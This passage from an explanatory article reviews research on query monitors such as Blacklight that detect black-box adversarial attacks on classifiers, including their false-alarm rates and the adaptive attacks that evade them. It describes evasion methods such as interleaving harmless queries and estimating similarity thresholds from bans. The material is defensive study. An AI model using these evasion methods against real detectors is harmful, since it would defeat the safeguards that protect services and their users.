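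Blacklight also works on text. Li and colleagues replaced each word with its embedding and fingerprinted the result. On IMDB film reviews, this detected 99.7% of the TextFooler attack's queries, starting with about the second query, and wrongly flagged 0.49% of ordinary queries.

Blacklight's developers also tried to evade it. Adding noise to the queries or rotating them didn't help. An attacker who stopped after each refusal and waited for the next daily reset would need about three years to finish even the fastest attack. Very large perturbations worked better. With a budget of about 38 brightness levels per value on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump escaped detection in 45% of runs, although a change that large is easy to see.

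### A hundred attacks on a monitored classifier

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues tested Blacklight independently in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024). They trained two copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with adversarial training. They attacked each copy 100 times with projected gradient descent (PGD) and 100 times with Square Attack, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every run eventually succeeded without a monitor. When a monitor was present, an attack succeeded only if it caused a misclassification before the monitor raised an alarm.

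| Classifier | PGD runs caught | Square Attack runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Adversarially trained | 93 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

Both rows used the same monitor. It did better with the adversarially trained network because that network took longer to fool. PGD often fooled the ordinary network in its first round, before the monitor had an earlier query to compare. Adversarial training and monitoring work well together because an attacker must send more queries to fool a more robust model.

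The PGD figures don't describe a realistic attack on a service. PGD needs the model's gradient, and Eykholt and colleagues accept that a service is very unlikely to return it. An attacker who has the weights can run PGD on their own computer and send only the result. The Square Attack results are more relevant, and there the attacker still succeeded 13 or 24 times out of 100. Li and colleagues' attackers never succeeded, probably in part because they had to produce a particular wrong label, which takes more queries than producing any wrong label.

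Eykholt and colleagues also tried hiding the attack among ordinary pictures. Their monitor stored only the last 50 queries. When the attacker sent 35 harmless pictures between rounds, the monitor caught 75 PGD runs and 67 Square Attack runs on the adversarially trained network. With still more harmless pictures, the attacker almost always succeeded. This method relies on the monitor's short history, and it would require many more harmless pictures against a monitor that stores a whole day's queries from all users.

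### Defending the system as well as the model

Eykholt and colleagues ran the experiment as part of a wider argument that researchers have made attacks too easy by testing models in isolation. In a typical paper, the attacker can send unlimited, unmonitored queries, while the defender gets one chance to build a model that withstands every attack. A real company can log queries, slow down a suspicious user, investigate and change its defences, so a defence can be worth having even if it only delays an attack.

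Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a 2023 paper on hospital software that detects suspicious access to patient records. In the paper's attack, a doctor or nurse hides one improper request among other requests chosen to mislead the model. The attacker has full access to the model and knows at least part of the access log. They estimate that this part would contain about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor who worked every day would see about 140. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then probably bypass the model.

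In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) conclude that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that companies have therefore given adversarial examples little priority. They found evasive phishing pages among those a commercial detector had marked as uncertain, but none of the attackers had used a published attack algorithm. They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which combines machine-learning models with a long series of checks for automation and improper access.

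The phishing sample could have missed the most skilful attackers, because if someone had used gradients to make the detector confidently label a page as harmless, the page would not have been among the uncertain ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new data. Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could make random changes to a file and keep the best version.

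MITRE's ATLAS catalogue contains some more elaborate cases. Eykholt and colleagues examined four of them, including the leak of Proofpoint's scores, and found that security researchers had carried out three. The fourth was a 2018 crime in which two fraudsters in China used a modified phone to feed deepfake pictures directly into a facial recognition system, and used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. In all four cases, the attackers could freely query the model or a copy of it, and Eykholt and colleagues found no sign that anyone was monitoring the queries.

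This evidence supports defending the whole system more than it supports query monitoring. A phisher who crops a logo and publishes the page sends no long series of similar queries, so Blacklight would have nothing to detect. For attacks that do rely on such queries, some papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but according to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, these attacks work less well on real cloud services.

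### Attacks that adapt to the monitor

Li and colleagues argued that if an attacker makes queries different enough to escape detection, the queries will reveal too little about the decision boundary to be useful. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that queries can escape detection and still be useful. Their method treats each refusal or ban as a sign that two queries were too similar, estimates from these how different the queries have to be, and adjusts an existing attack accordingly. It raised the best attack success rates against four monitors, including Blacklight, from near 0% to almost 100%.

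Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) later measured lower success rates in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. With Feng and colleagues' method, HopSkipJump succeeded against Blacklight on 35% of ImageNet pictures and the Boundary Attack on 55%. Neither succeeded on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues used only 20 pictures from each collection, tried two attacks and stopped after 50,000 queries, so their results don't rule out the earlier, higher rates. They also got past Blacklight's recommended settings with a simpler change to the Boundary Attack that disrupts the fingerprints. Li and colleagues had tested a similar idea and reported that it never succeeded.

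A stricter monitor would catch more of these attacks but would also flag more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out a limit for monitors that flag two pictures when their features are closer than a threshold:

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − false-positive rate) )

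Here δ is the random change between two attack queries, and M is the average distance between two pictures from honest users. K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the monitor's features scale the distance between pictures. Reducing false alarms requires a lower threshold, which lets smaller changes escape detection.

This limit is loose because it falls below 100% only if δ can be larger than the average distance between unrelated pictures, and most attacks need much smaller changes. Hooda and colleagues provide more useful measurements. They tested Blacklight and a similar monitor called PIHA, measuring false alarms on up to a million pictures. Whatever the threshold, detecting more attack queries meant more false alarms, and larger changes between queries made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both monitors did badly once the added noise exceeded about 1% of the brightness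 range.

### Honest users with similar pictures

Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet pictures. To make the test harder, Li and colleagues downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search terms, such as "teapot". The average rate was again 0.37%. The rate for frames from YouTube videos was 1.74%. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands.

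The online marketplace might wrongly refuse uploads more often than these rates suggest. Even at 0.37%, it would wrongly refuse 3,700 of every million. Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the Flickr and YouTube tests before measuring, but real sellers list the same item twice or upload a photograph again when the connection fails, and an identical copy matches all 50 hashes. The marketplace could ignore exact copies, since an attacker learns nothing new from them, but it would still have to deal with sellers who crop or brighten a photograph and try again.

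Security cameras are a much harder case, because successive pictures are almost the same. Lee and colleagues' method, from June 2026, uses the model's scores to tell these pictures from an attack. It works in two stages:

1. Group similar queries, using a looser test than Blacklight's. This catches more attacks but also more honest series.
2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, take the model's score for the class it gave the first picture, and follow that score through the series. A statistical test checks whether earlier scores help to predict later ones.

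In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to follow a pattern. Lee and colleagues expect the scores for camera pictures to vary without a pattern.

The test mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. On average over five attacks, the method had a true-positive rate of 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its false-positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, and the highest for a single attack was 0.09. With its default settings, Blacklight had a true-positive rate of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet. Its false-positive rates were 0.31 and 0.42, and the camera stills caused most of the false positives.

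The paper defines the false-positive rate in two ways, and 0.06 is too high for a busy service under either. If the rate is the share of honest queries that the method flags, it would flag 60,000 of every million honest uploads. If it is the share of flagged queries that are honest, it would be far higher where attacks are rare. However, the test is harder than most real traffic because it includes an unusually large number of camera stills.

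In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues prepared 400 series of 50 queries each: 100 from attacks, 100 of random pictures, 100 of noisy copies of one picture and 100 of camera stills. Their method flagged all the attacks and none of the others. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it flagged 97 of the noisy series and all 100 camera series as well. When they adjusted its settings to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 53 of the attacks.

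The extra stage takes time. The new method needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. When Square Attack beat the monitor in Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, it used only 12 to 18 queries on average, so some quick attacks would probably finish before the new method could identify them.

Feng and colleagues' method never succeeded against the new monitor within 50,000 queries. But Lee and colleagues ran this test only on the first stage. An attacker could also try to disguise the pattern in the scores, for example by reordering the queries.

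### What a monitor needs, and what never reaches it

A query monitor needs decoded pictures and a history of earlier ones. It can't work from encrypted packets or even compressed files, because a small change to a picture can alter much of its JPEG file. The marketplace could run Blacklight on its decrypting proxy if the proxy decoded every upload. This wouldn't require changing the classifier or giving the proxy access to it. Lee and colleagues' method also needs the classifier's scores, so it belongs in the model layer, even if the service shows users only a label.

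Blacklight detects repetition, so it would flag a series of similar pictures even if the classifier labelled all of them correctly. This is consistent with the argument that a filter can't recognise an adversarial example from its bytes.

A transferred example arrives in a single upload, so there is no repetition to detect. Training the surrogate may produce similar queries that a monitor can detect if the attacker makes new pictures from old ones, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind. Hooda and colleagues mention a monitor that could force such an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. But Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a surrogate with ordinary, varied pictures instead.

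Li and colleagues recommend combining Blacklight with adversarial training to defend against transferred examples. In their test on CIFAR-10, the combination stopped every attack that used a surrogate. But they used Papernot and colleagues' 2016 attack, which is much weaker than recent transfer attacks, so the result is only modest evidence for the combination.

Physical attacks pose a different problem for monitoring, because a car approaching a stop sign records many nearly identical frames whether or not the sign has stickers on it. A monitor that flagged similar images would raise an alarm at every sign. Ignoring video would prevent these false alarms, but the monitor would then miss the stickers.
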